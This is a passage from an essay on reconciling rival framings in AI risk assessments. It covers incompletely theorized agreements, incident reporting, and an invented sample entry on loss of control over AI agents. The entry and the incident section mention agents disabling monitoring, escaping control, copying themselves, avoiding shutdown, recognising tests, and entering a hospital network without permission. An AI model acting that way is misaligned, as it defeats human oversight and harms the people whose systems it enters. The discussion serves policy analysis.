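Some researchers think different approaches to rival framings suit different situations. One approach they describe, critical bridging, includes structured disagreement, such as debates or workshops between opponents. An assessment's writers could hold these before drafting a chapter, then publish a joint statement of where they still differ. This would take time. The adversarial collaboration on extinction took eight weeks, even though everyone in it was answering the same question.

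A third option is to report each finding once and add a table showing which findings matter in each frame. Before paying for a study, an official could use the table to see whether it would be decisive for one group and nearly irrelevant to another. Experts filling in the table would have to predict how other people would react to evidence, and they may caricature a frame they don't share. It would be safer to ask people who hold each frame to complete its column.

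People can agree on a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" in a 1995 article. For example, people may agree to protect an endangered species although some value it for its own sake and others hope it will yield a medicine. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), arguing that researchers concerned with near-term problems and those concerned with long-term ones could cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own perspectives. Dewulf and Biesbroek describe similar agreements in environmental negotiations.

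Public reporting of AI incidents might be such a measure. People who fear that AI will escape human control want early warnings, and people who study discrimination want a record of who has been harmed. But they will probably disagree about what counts as an "incident". An agent that tries to disable its monitoring and fails has hurt nobody, while a system that unfairly refuses someone a loan may be working as its designers intended. A reporting form that accepts both kinds of case would solve this problem.

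Agreements of this kind can also break down later. If years of reports contained no sign that AI was escaping control, some supporters would lose interest in paying for them, and the others might discover that they had depended on a coalition they never examined. The two AI bodies also avoid prescribing policy, so they could report that a measure has support under several frames but would have to leave the recommendation to somebody else.

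### A sample entry

These methods can be combined in a small space. Here is an invented entry on the control of AI agents, with illustrative ratings.

For example, an entry on loss of control over AI agents could cover whether agents might come to act outside human control in a way that nobody could reverse, leaving gradual dependence on AI to a separate entry. It would rate the evidence for each finding, such as that agents sometimes break their instructions (robust evidence, high agreement) and that future agents will be able to escape control permanently (limited evidence, low agreement). It would then list the disputes. Experts disagree about what future agents will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and what access people will give them, and tests of whether agents can copy themselves and avoid shutdown would help. Experts who accept the same small probability also disagree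 about how much to give up to reduce it. Lastly, the entry would show how the findings matter to people who see the problem as permanent loss of control and to those who see it as harm for which nobody answers. Agents can often tell when they are being tested, which is very important to the first group because tests may miss dangerous abilities, and important to the second if a company cites the tests in its defence. If an agent enters a hospital's network without permission, the first group sees a warning of what a stronger agent might do, while the second sees a wrong in itself, whatever happens later. If the operator gave the agent access it didn't need, the first group learns how an agent could get the opportunity to escape, and the second considers the access very important because it helps determine who is liable. A better estimate of the chance of extinction could change the first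 group's conclusion but would change very little for the second. Both views support keeping records of what agents do and limiting their access to what a task requires.

An official reading this entry could see that tests of self-copying would inform one dispute but not the other. The official could also require better records before either dispute is resolved.

The entry would be hard to write because the panel would have to agree that the disagreement about future agents is mainly factual, and some members might think that their opponents' forecasts rest on a poor choice of question. The panel would also have to decide whether two columns are enough. A nurse at the hospital might care less about escape or liability than about whether staff can still treat patients when the network fails, and that would need a third column. If the panel invited outside comments on the draft, it could publish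 the frames people proposed and its reasons for leaving any out.
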